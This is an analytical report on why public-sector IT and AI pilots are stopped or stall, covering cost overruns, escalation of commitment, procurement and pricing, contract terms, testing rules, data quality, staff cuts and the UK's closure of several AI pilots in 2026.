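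To explain the extreme cases, the team simulated a system of 300 components. A randomly chosen component ran over budget, and the overrun spread to every component that depended on it. About half the components had no such links, while one was linked to 75 others. Across 5,000 runs, the total costs also fitted a power law. The simulation shows only that linked components could produce such a pattern, since the team chose the number of links and assumed that overruns were passed on in full. If the explanation is right, though, a pilot linked to only some of a department's other systems will reveal little about the cost of linking it to all of them.

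Only 29 of the 367 firms that the team approached took part, and firms that track their costs and will share them probably manage projects better than others. The team also left out terminated projects, which matter most for judging decisions to stop. The team argues that including them would make the record look worse. That is likely but not certain, because a project cancelled after spending a tenth of its budget would count as far under budget. The cost ratios also don't measure the quality of the finished systems. For later years, the paper cites a US Defense Department report that only 35% of its IT projects were within budget in the year ending in 2020.

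### Why failing projects continue

A project can cost twenty times its estimate only if somebody keeps approving the money. Escalation of commitment means continuing to spend on a failing project because of what has already been invested in it. The idea comes largely from a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, in which business students played an executive dividing research money between parts of a company. Students who learned that their own earlier choice had done badly gave it more money than students who had inherited the choice from someone else. Staw proposed that people spend more to justify their first decision.

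Later experiments have not clearly confirmed Staw's finding. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, the entry for his study in FORRT's online record of replications, lists a failed replication by Białek and colleagues (2021) and a mixed result by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022). Two replications cannot settle whether the finding holds, but it is too uncertain to treat as a law of behaviour.

For IT projects, the evidence comes from a survey of IT auditors that Mark Keil, who also co-wrote the overrun study, published with two colleagues in 2000. Goldfinch reports that the survey tied runaway projects most closely to the completion effect, the tendency to keep going because a project seems nearly finished. Knowing whether this effect was present was enough to classify more than 70% of the projects correctly. The effect is especially strong in software, because teams can report a system as 90% complete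 for half of the project. However, the auditors were describing projects from memory, and knowing that a project had dragged on may have made it easier to recall it as nearly finished.

One remedy is to have someone other than the original sponsor decide whether to continue a project. Staw and Jerry Ross had recommended this mainly on the basis of research with students. *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) tried it in a working organisation and found conditional support for separating the decision to start from the decision to continue, but none for another recommendation, reducing the risk of project failure. For the claims tool, the official who launched the pilot would present the results and a different official would decide whether to continue. The advice is easy to follow and sensible on other grounds, though the evidence for it is modest.

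### Nine Estonian systems

Most of this research looks at failures or costs, but the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Management of software development projects in public sector* also includes successes. It covers nine information systems belonging to eight ministries. According to the press release, *The National Audit Office analysed why the state's software development projects fail* (2019), a project failed if it did not meet its budget, deadline and required functions. Five projects succeeded, including the building register and the public procurement register, and four failed.

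| Failed system | Purpose | Causes the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| ETIS2 | Research information | Requirements changed during development; the schedule was too optimistic |
| e-Täitur | Bailiffs' enforcement cases | The project's head ignored users' needs; roles were unclear and cooperation was poor |
| SKAIS2 | Social protection | Nobody had described or simplified the work processes; laws kept changing; roles were unclear and funding was a problem |
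| UUSIS | Police identification and proceedings | Laws kept changing; developers and money were short; quality control was weak; the old system was hard to replace |

The gap Heeks describes between design and reality is clear in e-Täitur and SKAIS2, and the optimism Goldfinch describes is clear in the schedule for ETIS2. The repeated changes in the law also show that an office's circumstances can shift during a project, which neither theory stresses. A design that fitted at the start may therefore no longer fit at the end.

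Passing the auditors' test did not prove that a system was useful. The auditors found it hard to tell whether the software met users' needs in six of the nine projects, including at least two of the five that passed. Four projects, including one that passed, had begun without an estimate of yearly maintenance costs. The test also did not cover harm, so a benefits system could have passed it while wrongly refusing people money.

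Nine projects are too few to give a national failure rate. An earlier audit by the same office, *Results of the development of the state's information systems*, found that only three of six developments had finished on time and as planned, so there is no sign of a large change between the two audits. However, the office reported in *Information technology investments and expenditure of public authorities* (2025) that public bodies' IT spending had doubled in six years.

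The auditors advised agencies to develop software in smaller stages, so that problems would appear in time to fix them. Some agencies had thought this workable but dropped the idea because they believed European Union funding rules did not allow it. The responsible ministry had not determined whether that was true.

### When stopping many pilots is healthy

A common defence of high stop rates follows from the case for small stages. If small trials are cheap and failed systems are expensive, a government that stops most of its pilots is saving money. Suppose a trial of an AI tool costs £500,000 and a full system costs £20 million. If a department trials ten tools and continues with two, the eight stopped trials have cost £4 million, a fifth of the planned price of one full system that fails. The failed system might also cost far more than planned.

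But the comparison takes for granted that the eight stopped ideas were the bad ones. Suppose that two of the ten ideas are good and would each bring £60 million in benefits, while the other eight would bring nothing. The table gives the average result of four approaches, in millions of pounds:

| What the department does | Trials | Full systems | Benefits | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds one idea with no trial | 0 | 20 | 12 | −8 |
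| Builds two ideas with no trials | 0 | 40 | 24 | −16 |
| Tries ten, builds the two that worked | 5 | 40 | 120 | +75 |
| Tries ten, builds two for reasons unrelated to the results | 5 | 40 | 24 | −21 |

In the last two rows the department stops 80% of its pilots, but one approach gains £75 million and the other loses £21 million. Trials whose results nobody uses are worse than no trials by exactly the £5 million they cost. Results go unused when a budget round, a new minister or a lapsed contract decides which tools survive. Escalation has a similar effect, because a sponsor who is too committed to a bad tool will continue it whatever the pilot found.

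If a share *q* of the systems that go ahead are good, the department gains 120*q* − 45 million pounds, so it breaks even when *q* is 37.5%. Picking at random would make *q* 20%. If both full systems cost 2.1 times their estimates, as the average public project did in the overrun data, the break-even share rises to about 74%. Fat-tailed costs strengthen the case for testing before building, but they also mean a mildly informative pilot may not be enough.

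A stop rate by itself is therefore weak evidence of good management. A better test is whether the pilots that went ahead had better results than the ones that stopped. The Department of Veterans Affairs' stated reason for dropping SoKAT, the suicide prevention tool, would count in the department's favour on that test. A department can pass this test on financial results without improving safety.

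GovTech Review's *The folly of 'fail fast'* argues that software firms' habit of failing quickly and moving on suits government badly when it undermines public confidence. The worry is reasonable for pilots with real cases, because the £500,000 leaves out the harm to a claimant whose payment a faulty trial delayed. But it is also a reason to keep early trials small and away from real decisions, since a failed national system would damage confidence more than a failed pilot in three offices.

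### What is different about AI

The Estonian auditors could ask whether a system had its required functions because developers of ordinary software can usually specify and test those functions before release. A payroll program should calculate pay correctly in both Tallinn and Tartu. But an AI model learns patterns from past data, and its error rate depends on how closely new cases resemble the old ones, as FEMA's officials recognised with their damage model. Nobody can know how well the claims tool works on one department's claimants without testing it on that department's records, so many honest AI trials will have disappointing results. A high stop rate is therefore less embarrassing for AI than for payroll systems, provided that the trials tested the models on local data and officials acted on the results.

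Performance can also decline after a successful pilot. Benefit rules change, new kinds of claimant apply, and people who commit fraud learn what to avoid. In the pilot, reviewers found errors in 24% of the claims that the tool picked. If each review costs £50 and each error found saves £400, the department gains an average of £46 per review. If the rate falls to 12% two years later, the department loses an average of £2 per review, even with the same software.

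To interpret that fall, the department needs to keep checking a random sample of claims. If errors in the random sample have also halved, from 8% to 4%, the tool still finds errors at three times the random rate, and there are fewer errors to find. If the random rate is still 8%, the tool has become worse and needs to be retrained or retired. By then it runs in every office under a long contract, and the official who has to decide may be the one who recommended it. The pressure to keep using it is stronger than it was during the pilot, when three offices could have gone back to their old method within a week.

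## How contracts, prices and purchasing time stop a pilot

After the claims tool has worked in three offices, the department still has to buy it for the others. The pilot agreement may not cover that, so good results often lead to a new purchase with its own budget, timetable and legal work. The department can lose a sound tool during this process even if nobody doubts that it works.

GAO interviewed officials at five US agencies and sorted their difficulties in buying AI into six groups: finding technical experts, securing rights to data and intellectual property, slow contracting, defining requirements and contract terms, testing, and working out the cost. Officials at all five reported all six. The interviews are good evidence of where buyers struggle, but they don't show how many pilots each difficulty ended.

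### Trial money and running money

Departments usually pay for a pilot with a one-off sum and for a working service from their main budget. Suppose the claims tool's pilot cost £500,000, and running the tool everywhere would cost £3 million a year for licences, computing and staff to check the results. The pilot ends in June with good results, but the department has no money for the wider service because it settled its main budget in the spring and set nothing aside for a tool it had not yet tested. Officials can wait nine months for the next budget, take the money from another service, or let the three offices carry on with what remains of the trial fund.

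Denmark's government paid for a series of AI trials in municipalities and regions. In an evaluation by the country's digital agency (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, 2024), several of these local bodies said they could not have given the projects priority within their own budgets. Six completed projects were already in normal operation, and all six had produced financial gains. Outside money helped to start the trials, but a municipality that could not afford a trial may also struggle to afford the service. When it has to pay for the service itself, a tool that saves money has an advantage over one that only makes decisions fairer.

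North Macedonia's State Audit Office found in *Кога вештачката интелигенција останува само идеја* ("When artificial intelligence remains only an idea", 2025) that the national innovation fund had helped to pay for 48 AI projects since 2012, at a cost of €6.1 million. Public bodies had put none of them into use. The auditors blamed poor transparency, weak publicity and the lack of a systematic approach. Some of the projects may have been products for private customers, so they should not all count as failed government pilots.

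Funding also comes up in a wider European review, the *Parallel Audit on AI* by EUROSAI, the European association of audit offices. In it, 12 national offices concluded that progress stalls where strategy, funding, governance, data and skills advance separately. This is consistent with a gap between money for trials and money for running a system, but the finding covers these conditions together and can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

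Free trials can create the same gap. In 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA) launched USAi, a platform where federal agencies could try chatbots and other generative AI tools for free. In September 2026, Dille (2026) reported in the trade publication MeriTalk that agencies now had to pay a platform fee plus the cost of their use. GSA had announced the change in its budget document, but in May its chief AI officer was still working out the charges with agencies. An agency that wanted to continue therefore had to budget without knowing the price.

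### Requirements and the two-year wait

Before inviting bids, a department has to write down what the tool must do. Staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs were buying Automated Decision Support, software that helps assess veterans' benefit claims. They told GAO that they had struggled to set good criteria for choosing a supplier because they lacked technical expertise.

A buyer of the claims tool without such expertise might require 90% accuracy. If 8% of claims contain errors, software that flags nothing is right about 92% of claims and meets the requirement. A useful contract would instead specify how many errors reviewers should find among the claims the tool picks, compared with a random sample.

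Some buyers don't set clear requirements. Maven is a US military program that uses AI to find possible targets in satellite and aerial images for people to assess. The Defense Department wanted the technology quickly and first funded it without well-defined requirements. Officials told GAO that, as a result, they could not hold suppliers to the weekly deliveries the work depended on. They are now adding performance requirements before awarding more contracts.

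Maven continued despite its vague requirements, so they do not always stop a program. This is a safety concern because a department that has not specified how well a targeting model must perform has no contractual ground for rejecting a poor one. The military may have tested the models in other ways, but the early contracts did not help it do so.

Leaders at Veterans Affairs said that a contract under the general federal purchasing rules can take two years to award, including up to a year for approval. They said many agencies struggle to move from pilot to production because of this process and the required market research. They added that by the time the contract is awarded, what agencies are buying is no longer innovative.

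If buying the claims tool took two years after a six-month pilot, the gap would be four times as long as the pilot. Starting the purchase alongside the pilot would shorten the gap, but officials would have to write the requirements before they had the pilot's results to guide them. Some delay is avoidable. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has noticed that agencies often involve their purchasing and technical teams too late, according to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*.

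A slow purchase is not a safety check, because the time passes whether or not anybody examines the tool. The delay can even weaken the evidence, since the supplier may have replaced the underlying model twice during those two years. The pilot's results would then describe a product that the department can no longer buy.

### Faster routes with missing terms

Agencies can avoid much of the wait by ordering from an existing government contract. GSA runs catalogues of approved suppliers with agreed prices for this purpose. FEMA, the disaster agency, used one to buy its tool for drafting local disaster plans because it could not meet its deadlines with a new contract. But officials told GAO that this route limited the AI terms they could include, so they could not require the supplier to run tests after the award to improve the planning features.

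Before FEMA retired the tool, if staff had suspected that its drafts left out a flood risk, they could have checked the drafts themselves. But the contract gave them no right to make the supplier test the tool and fix it.

FEMA's model for estimating damage from aerial photographs had a different problem with its contract. The agency had not obtained certain data rights when it awarded the contract, so it could not share the model's results with other federal and state partners. A pilot inside one agency might never expose that problem, which appears when the agency tries to use the tool in a real disaster and several governments need the same map.

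FedScoop reported that current and former government IT officials are concerned that GSA's government-wide AI deals leave out each agency's mission and make it unclear who should hold suppliers to account. A former acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation argued that contracts need to be tied to what each agency wants the supplier to do. Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the government fails to secure enough transparency, audit rights and safeguards when it buys AI through commercial routes that were not designed for AI.

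The Defense Department has another fast route, the "other transaction agreement", which is generally exempt from the standard purchasing rules. In July 2025 it signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. Under certain conditions, one agreement can cover both a prototype and the production that follows, which removes one cause of the gap after a pilot. GAO has found that these agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency, so the faster route may leave outsiders with less evidence to check later.

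### Prices that appear late, and prices that are too low

A small trial can obscure how much full deployment would cost. The Army wanted AI to improve targeting on its planned XM-30 combat vehicle, and suppliers' proposals included prices of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. At that rate, a ten-vehicle trial would cost $3 million a year. Army officials told GAO that licences for the whole fleet would have cost more than $500 million a year, on top of the cost of the vehicles. They rejected the proposal and are looking for cheaper terms.

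The Army's decision made sense on cost, and it kept one company's targeting software out of the vehicles, at least for now. It does not show whether the software would have picked out the wrong targets, and the Army could still buy it if the supplier offered a low enough price.

Licences are only part of the cost of an AI tool. Officials on Project Linchpin, which builds AI infrastructure for the Army, said government buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the cost of the computing and other infrastructure it needs over time. Buyers then learn that a tool is too expensive to keep only after they have begun to depend on it.

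Very low prices cause the opposite problem. In 2025, GSA began negotiating government-wide deals, under its OneGov program, that gave agencies leading AI products for a dollar or less each. GSA says agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). In that article, Tillipman warns that the nominal price makes a purchase look low-risk, while the full costs and the loss of bargaining power come later. Staff build their work around a tool and find it painful to switch.

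Companies have since started to replace the low prices with charges for use. In September, GSA announced a 27-month agreement that gives agencies half off OpenAI's charges per token, a small unit of text. GSA's *Buy SI* ("super intelligence") price list, updated on November 25, has a similar offer from Anthropic of 40% off until January 2029. Google's product still costs 47 cents per agency until February 2027.

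A trial at 47 cents shows whether staff like the tool, but not whether they would miss it enough to justify the full price. Nobody has to justify spending 47 cents, whereas an official who must justify $2 million has to gather some evidence of value and may find evidence of harm while doing so. Tools therefore tend to survive at low prices and be dropped at high ones, regardless of their quality.

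### AI that nobody ordered

Some AI reaches a public service without a pilot. GSA bought software to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and the supplier offered a customer-service chatbot as an extra. Officials told GAO that the chatbot did not address any requirement they had defined. Agencies can get new features quickly this way, but GAO warned that buying AI without contract terms that cover it increases the risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", when a model becomes less reliable over time.

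A maintenance chatbot is unlikely to hurt many people, but the same route could be more serious in a benefits department. The supplier of the department's case-management system could add a feature that ranks claims by urgency and switch it on in a routine update. The feature would do much the same job as the claims tool, but without the random comparison group or the board. It also would not appear in counts of stopped pilots, because it was never a pilot.

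Public bodies may not know how much AI they run. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* describes a 2026 report by the audit office of New South Wales, Australia, on ten agencies with significant AI use. All ten keep an AI register, but only four record the AI they have formally assessed.

Staff can bypass purchasing altogether. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that the one approved generative AI website, Microsoft Copilot Chat, accounted for only 6% of provincial staff's use of popular generative AI sites between April and August 2025, and unapproved sites for the other 94%. Slow purchasing probably encourages some of this, since an employee who has to wait two years for an official tool can open a free one in seconds. If so, a difficult purchase may block a tool that officials would have tested while staff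 keep using an untested one.

### What the 2025 federal memo requires

The US government's main response to these problems is a memo known as M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). OMB goes through a purchase phase by phase:

| Phase | What OMB asks agencies to do | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Bring together experts in areas such as purchasing, IT, privacy and law; list likely risks; judge early whether the use is high-impact | Maven's undefined requirements; the shortage of experts at Veterans Affairs |
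| Market research | See products demonstrated in realistic conditions; define the results wanted | Reliance on suppliers' claims |
| Invitation to bid | Disclose likely high-impact uses; ask for clear prices and for data and models that another supplier could take over | Late prices; dependence on one supplier |
| Selection and award | Test the proposed products; write in rights to data, regular testing and monitoring | FEMA's missing test terms and data rights |
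| Running the contract | Monitor performance and risk; compare value with cost; set criteria for ending use | Tools that get worse or stop being worth the money |
| Closing the contract | Settle access to data and anything derived from it | Loss of records when a supplier leaves |

The rules on testing are the most useful for safety. An agency that evaluates a product independently must use data that it has defined itself, that the supplier cannot see, and that resemble the live data as closely as possible. For the claims tool, the department would withhold from the supplier several thousand past claims whose errors reviewers had already found. The supplier would then gain nothing from having tuned its model to a public set of examples. High-impact uses must also meet the risk rules in a companion memo, M-25-21.

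Other parts are weaker. Agencies must test proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable" and set criteria for ending use "where practicable", so a hurried buyer could skip both. They should only "consider" requiring notice of new AI features in products under contract. OMB exempts common commercial products that contain AI but have substantial other purposes, such as a word processor that suggests text. The exemption is reasonable for spelling correction, but it might also have covered the maintenance software if it was widely on sale, even though its chatbot could give staff wrong instructions.

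GSA has since tightened the rules for its own contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a standard clause that took effect in October 2026 and expressly covers document and productivity tools that include AI. Suppliers must tell the government within seven days about a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance. The government can run its own assessments of a language model and suspend its use at any time. An official could stop a dangerous model within hours, though the clause also allows suspension for reasons other than safety. The notice rule depends on suppliers recognising and admitting that an update has made their product worse.

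It is too early to tell whether the memo works. It covers purchases that agencies opened to bids from September 30, 2025, and contracts they renew after that date. The contracts GAO examined date from September 2018 to February 2025, before the memo applied, so they show only the problems OMB was trying to solve. The memo also exempts AI that is part of a national security system, which probably excludes Maven and the XM-30. It doesn't address the gap between funding for a trial and funding to run the service, so a department could follow every step, finish a successful pilot and have no money to continue.

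### Small test contracts and payment by use

Maven's later managers improved the process by giving relatively small contracts to several AI companies and testing their products before committing to a larger purchase. A benefits department could do the same by paying three suppliers £150,000 each to score the same set of past claims. The total of £450,000 would be slightly less than the £500,000 cost of piloting one supplier's tool.

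The department would learn which tool found the most errors and which sent too many older claimants for review. It could also make each supplier quote a price for national use while all three were still competing. A supplier that has already won the pilot has much less reason to offer a low price. Officials could also avoid vague requirements, because they would see what good performance looks like before writing it into a contract. But tests on past claims cannot show how staff will use the scores. The winner still needs a pilot in real offices, and it also faces the two-year wait unless the test contract includes an option to expand.

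GSA chose payment by use for USAi because it did not expect most employees to use the service much. A department with 10,000 staff would spend £2.4 million a year on licences at £20 a month each. If only 2,000 staff used the tool regularly, and each used £30 worth a month, payment by use would cost £720,000 a year. It would cost more than licences if more than about 6,700 staff used the tool that much.

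Payment by use also helps a department estimate what a national service would cost. If three offices spend £2 per claim, the department can work out the national cost from the number of claims, which it could not do from a free trial. The estimate can still be wrong, since staff may find new uses for the tool, and GSA advises agencies to set limits because costs can grow quickly. Payment by use could also weaken safety testing. Every test adds to the bill, whereas under a flat licence several thousand extra test claims cost nothing more, so a manager who is short of money could decide to test less.

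Australia is trying a shared platform, GovAI, so that each agency does not have to buy its own. The Department of Finance (2026) reports that eight agencies are using it to build and test proofs of concept, and that it should reduce costs and shorten purchasing and deployment times. An eight-week trial of its chat tool, for up to 5,000 people, began in April 2026. Sharing should remove much of the repeated contracting, but the experience of USAi suggests that agencies will still need their own funding once the trial period ends.

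### When the purchase itself is the safety gate

A lack of money, a slow approval or a $300,000 licence fee stops fair and unfair tools alike. But requirements and testing rights determine whether officials can find out that a tool is harmful and refuse it, so a purchase that includes both can work as a safety check. An Ontario purchase shows that harmful systems can still get through even when the buyer runs tests.

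Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, set up a list of approved suppliers of AI scribes, which record a medical consultation and write up the notes. It gave every bidder the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals checked the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario found errors in the notes from all 20 suppliers that the agency later approved. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

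The suppliers passed because of how bids were scored. Bidders needed 371 points out of 530, with no minimum for any single criterion. Accurate notes were worth 20 points, controls against bias 10, system security 63, and a presence in Ontario 159. A bidder could therefore score zero for accuracy, bias and security and still pass with as many as 437 points. A bidder with no presence in Ontario would have needed every other point to pass.

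The tests may also have made the products look better than they were. Suppliers produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them, but nobody watched. A supplier could have run a recording ten times and sent in the best result.

The auditors recommended minimum scores for accuracy, bias and security in future AI purchases. If the agency had rejected every system that recorded the wrong drug in testing, 8 of the 20 suppliers would have remained. Rejecting every system that missed key mental health details in either test would have left only 3.

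Such strict rules might have caused needless stops. Doctors are supposed to review the notes, although the scribes did not have to make them confirm they had. A scribe that makes some mistakes may also still write better notes than a tired doctor. Supply Ontario could have tested this by asking a few doctors to write notes from the same two recordings and having the evaluators mark them alongside the software's.

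## How data, old systems and changed priorities stop a pilot

A department can have a signed contract and a budget for the claims tool and still fail to bring it into service. During a pilot, a small team makes up for what the tool lacks by correcting the data, copying scores from one system to another and answering questions from staff. There is no such team in full service unless somebody decides to pay for one.

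### What the pilot team did by hand

Suppose the claims from the three offices reach the model as an extract, a copy of some of the department's records taken at a particular moment. Every Monday an analyst exports it from the old payments computer, merges duplicate records and fills in missing dates. If 5% of the 6,000 pilot claims need correcting and each takes ten minutes, the analyst spends 50 hours on corrections over six months, and probably nobody mentions this in the results. In a national service with three million claims, 5% is 150,000 records, which would take 25,000 hours to correct, or about 15 people working full time for a year. If the department does not hire them, the model will score uncorrected records, and the board can no longer rely on the pilot's finding that 24% of the claims the model picked contained errors.

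A weekly extract also goes out of date. A claimant who reports a new job on Tuesday could appear on Friday's list as someone who failed to report one. A live link to the payments computer would solve this, but a legacy system may only process updates overnight. The contractor who maintains it may also have a queue of changes required by law, such as the yearly increase in benefit rates, which could delay the link for months. A department in a hurry might launch with the weekly extract anyway and put honest claimants through reviews.

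Staff also have to change how they work. A reviewer who has always chosen claims by experience now has to work through somebody else's list. Some tools need ongoing work from the offices that adopt them. Estonia has spent more than €6 million on Bürokratt, a chatbot that public bodies can add to their websites, and ten bodies use it. The National Audit Office of Estonia found that the quality of the chatbot's answers depends largely on how much each body contributes to training it.

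The claims tool may also lack an owner. The digital unit ran the pilot, the fraud team would get the credit for savings, the IT department would pay for the link, and office managers would lose staff time. All of them could support the tool while expecting one of the others to run it. Unless one manager is responsible for both the errors it finds and the people it wrongly flags, the pilot is likely to stall when the digital unit moves on to its next project.

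### Poor records and scarce skills in Estonia

The Estonian auditors asked 48 public bodies to rate their own data, and 38 rated it satisfactory or poor. The questionnaire defined "satisfactory" as good enough for certain AI tools but an obstacle to many projects. A third of the bodies were doing nothing to assess or improve their data. In the health system, doctors type much of the information about patients as free text, which software cannot easily analyse.

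Of the 20 bodies that had built AI tools, 16 named data quality as a main obstacle, 13 named funding, 12 a lack of technical knowledge, 10 legal restrictions and 8 poor IT infrastructure. The auditors thought infrastructure had not held projects back much, since most tools ran on existing systems and had no special requirements. That may change, because most of the tools were still in testing and many had probably not yet needed a link to the systems that run daily services.

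The skills shortage affects buyers as well as builders. Public bodies had too few people who could describe the tool they needed, and interviews at ministries confirmed that staff proposed few ideas of their own. Another 37 of the 48 had no strategy or action plan for AI, so there was no agreed next step after a successful test.

The auditors also collected reasons why planned tools had never reached development, let alone a pilot. Seven bodies cited a lack of money and competence, two cited the sensitivity of the data, and two cited imprecise models or failed attempts, including cases where ordinary automation was cheaper. The numbers are small, and officials may find it easier to blame the budget than to admit that their idea did not work. Still, the answers suggest that most of the plans ended before anyone had evidence of whether the tool was useful or harmful.

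### Data protection as an obstacle and as a gate

European data protection law requires a public body to have a lawful basis, such as a person's consent, before processing that person's data. The Estonian auditors discuss this among the obstacles to AI, but their overview gives one example of the law being a needless obstacle and another of it working as intended.

The auditors found that many organisations had delayed or interrupted AI projects because they had difficulty meeting the rules. Organisations did not know the rules well enough, and this uncertainty made them more likely to abandon the work. The auditors do not name the projects, so outsiders cannot check whether the law prohibited any of them. If the law did not prohibit a project and the tool was sound, the organisation stopped needlessly, without any lawyer having objected.

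Rules on patient data can stop a health pilot. In Estonia, health services can use a patient's data only once treatment has begun, such as with a doctor's appointment, and the law prohibits using it in an AI tool without a legal basis. A developer therefore cannot put the records of every patient in the country into a model just because more data would make it more accurate. The rule protects people from losing control of their medical history to a system they have never heard of.

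But the rule does not test whether a tool works. A hospital could have a lawful basis for using a tool that gives bad advice. The rule could also block an accurate tool that searched records for patients on dangerous combinations of medicines, until the legislature or the patients provided a lawful basis for it. People can reasonably disagree about whether blocking it would be needless, depending on how much weight they give to privacy.

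Officials can tell an obstacle from a gate by asking whether anybody has answered the legal question. Suppose a lawyer tells the claims team that it may use payment records but not the medical reports that claimants sent in for a disability benefit. The team removes the reports and tests the model again, and the share of the claims it picks that contain errors falls from 24% to 22%. The legal objection has protected claimants, and the pilot continues. If the team had given up when somebody mentioned data protection in a meeting, the medical reports would have been just as safe, but the department would have lost the tool.

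The Estonian auditors want the responsible ministry to offer guidance, training and advice on the law. They also say that each organisation must assess the harm a security breach could cause and how the tool's decisions affect people's rights. That assessment is much closer to a safety gate than the question of lawful basis is, if a bad result can stop the project.

### When the staff leave

A department can also lose the skills it had for a pilot. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, 77 of them still in development. In *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), GAO describes what happened when the agency cut its workforce in 2025.

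In January 2025, a team under the IRS's chief technology officer supported 11 AI uses meant as proofs of concept for the rest of the agency. By May, half the team had left and the IRS had not renewed two contracts that supplied extra staff. The chief technology officer paused or suspended support for ten of the 11 uses because of a lack of resources.

The IRS's research and analytics group lost 63 people who had worked on AI full or part time, about a tenth of its staff. The team that oversees AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its employees and contractors. This left fewer people to find any harmful projects among those that continued. In February 2026 the IRS brought back a panel of independent experts, including lawyers and data scientists, to review high-impact uses of AI. The quality of its reviews depends on how much time the members have for them.

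Staff cuts in other teams can also leave a tool unused. The IRS has a model that ranks tax returns for audit, but an official told GAO that the agency might never deploy it because there may be nobody left to do the audits. Officials also expect fewer audits to produce less data on which returns were wrong, and they need that data to retrain their models when tax law changes. The claims tool has the same weakness, because a department that cuts its reviewers also loses the random checks that would show whether the tool was getting worse.

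The IRS may have cancelled one of its translation tools needlessly. It ended the contract without consulting the officials responsible for the tool. Its users said it had advantages over another IRS translation tool, including a glossary of tax terms that staff could improve. The other tool had some technical advantages, which IT officials had been working to add to the cancelled one. Nobody seems to have compared the two before deciding which to keep, though paying for both may well have been wasteful, and people tend to remember a lost tool fondly.

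GAO found that several groups at the IRS oversaw individual AI uses, but none managed AI spending across the agency. It also found that more than a quarter of the entries in the IRS's internal inventory lacked information on how the use would benefit the agency. These gaps would have made it hard for anyone reviewing contracts to tell a valuable tool from a redundant one. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include a plan for AI skills, but its human resources official said strategic plans had to come first. Under a hiring freeze, the agency mostly has to retrain the staff it still has.

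### Fewer and larger projects in Britain

In March 2025, before Britain's own priorities changed, the Public Accounts Committee doubted that planned reforms to digital leadership and pay would close a skills gap that earlier attempts had failed to close. Meanwhile, central experts were helping departments test AI tools through the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme.

The Government Digital Service reviewed the programme in June 2026, ten months after announcing it. AI tools had summarised more than 150,000 meetings for probation staff, and an NHS fund had supported AI on millions of scans. The tools were heavily used, but these figures don't measure the benefit. Teams that tried to expand their pilots had trouble with purchasing and with data that was not ready. They also repeated one another's work, which spread central help thinly over many similar projects.

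The service concluded that most barriers lie outside any single project, and it is moving to a smaller number of large programmes, including a national AI tutor for schools. There is a good case for this, because one central team can settle the legal basis for using pupils' records once, whereas ten separate pilots would each need their own lawyers. The technology department (DSIT) reported in *Prime Minister's AI Exemplars* that centrally funded experts had sped up delivery at one exemplar and strengthened its evaluation and governance. However, this is only one project, and the department both paid for the experts and judged the result.

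Some of the duplication was probably useful, because two departments that test similar tools on their own cases each get evidence that the other's test could not provide. A large programme also affects more people if it goes wrong, and officials who have announced a national AI tutor will find it harder to stop than a trial in three schools.

Departments can share code to avoid duplicating work without running one large project. The government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence made a note-taking tool called Minute and piloted it in 22 councils. The Ministry of Justice adapted the code for probation officers, piloted its own version in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales, and expanded it to 1,000 officers in October 2025, according to the incubator's *Building better frontline services*. Early results showed that it halved note-taking time. Because the ministry had taken charge of its own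 version, that version did not depend on the incubator's plans.

### The tools that Britain closed in spring 2026

On 1 April 2026 Ian Murray, then minister for digital government and data, wrote to a House of Commons committee that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had closed several AI pilots, paused a strategy on when to build technology and when to buy it, and moved its work on ethics guidance into a data-sharing programme (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data*, 2026). His overall reason was to speed up the replacement of outdated systems, which the department called "our most urgent task", according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026).

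Murray named four tools. The results below come mostly from the incubator, which built them and had an interest in their success.

| Tool | Purpose | Published results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redbox | A secure chatbot to help civil servants draft, summarise and prepare briefings | More than 6,000 users and 1.3 million messages | Retired in 2025; the trade department runs its own successor |
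| Parlex | Searching and analysing parliamentary debates, questions and committee hearings | More than 700 active users | Closed, according to the letter; a component that lets other AI tools search the debates is public |
| Caddy | Finding answers for advisers at Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with benefits, debt and housing | In a randomised trial, 80% of answers needed no revision and response times halved | Closed, according to the letter; the incubator still listed it as live in July |
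| Medguard | Helping pharmacists spot risks in patients who take many medicines | Fully correct in 46.9% of 277 cases | Tool dropped as unworkable; study published |

Murray wrote that the pilots had shown how AI can improve efficiency at work, and that more modern, widely available platforms had overtaken several of them. That explanation fits Redbox well, since civil servants used it for general tasks such as drafting emails. In *Building better government*, the incubator explains that it retired the tool in 2025, before Murray's letter, because departments by then had Microsoft Copilot and Google's Gemini.

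Redbox survived at the Department for Business and Trade, which had been adapting the code for two years, partly for confidential documents. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) explains that the department's version now has tools for particular jobs, such as checking the argument and evidence in papers for ministers. The department quotes a policy adviser's praise but gives no measurement of time saved. Still, its decision to continue suggests that general chatbots did not meet every need. Closing the central version was probably sensible, and the department could keep using the code because it was public.

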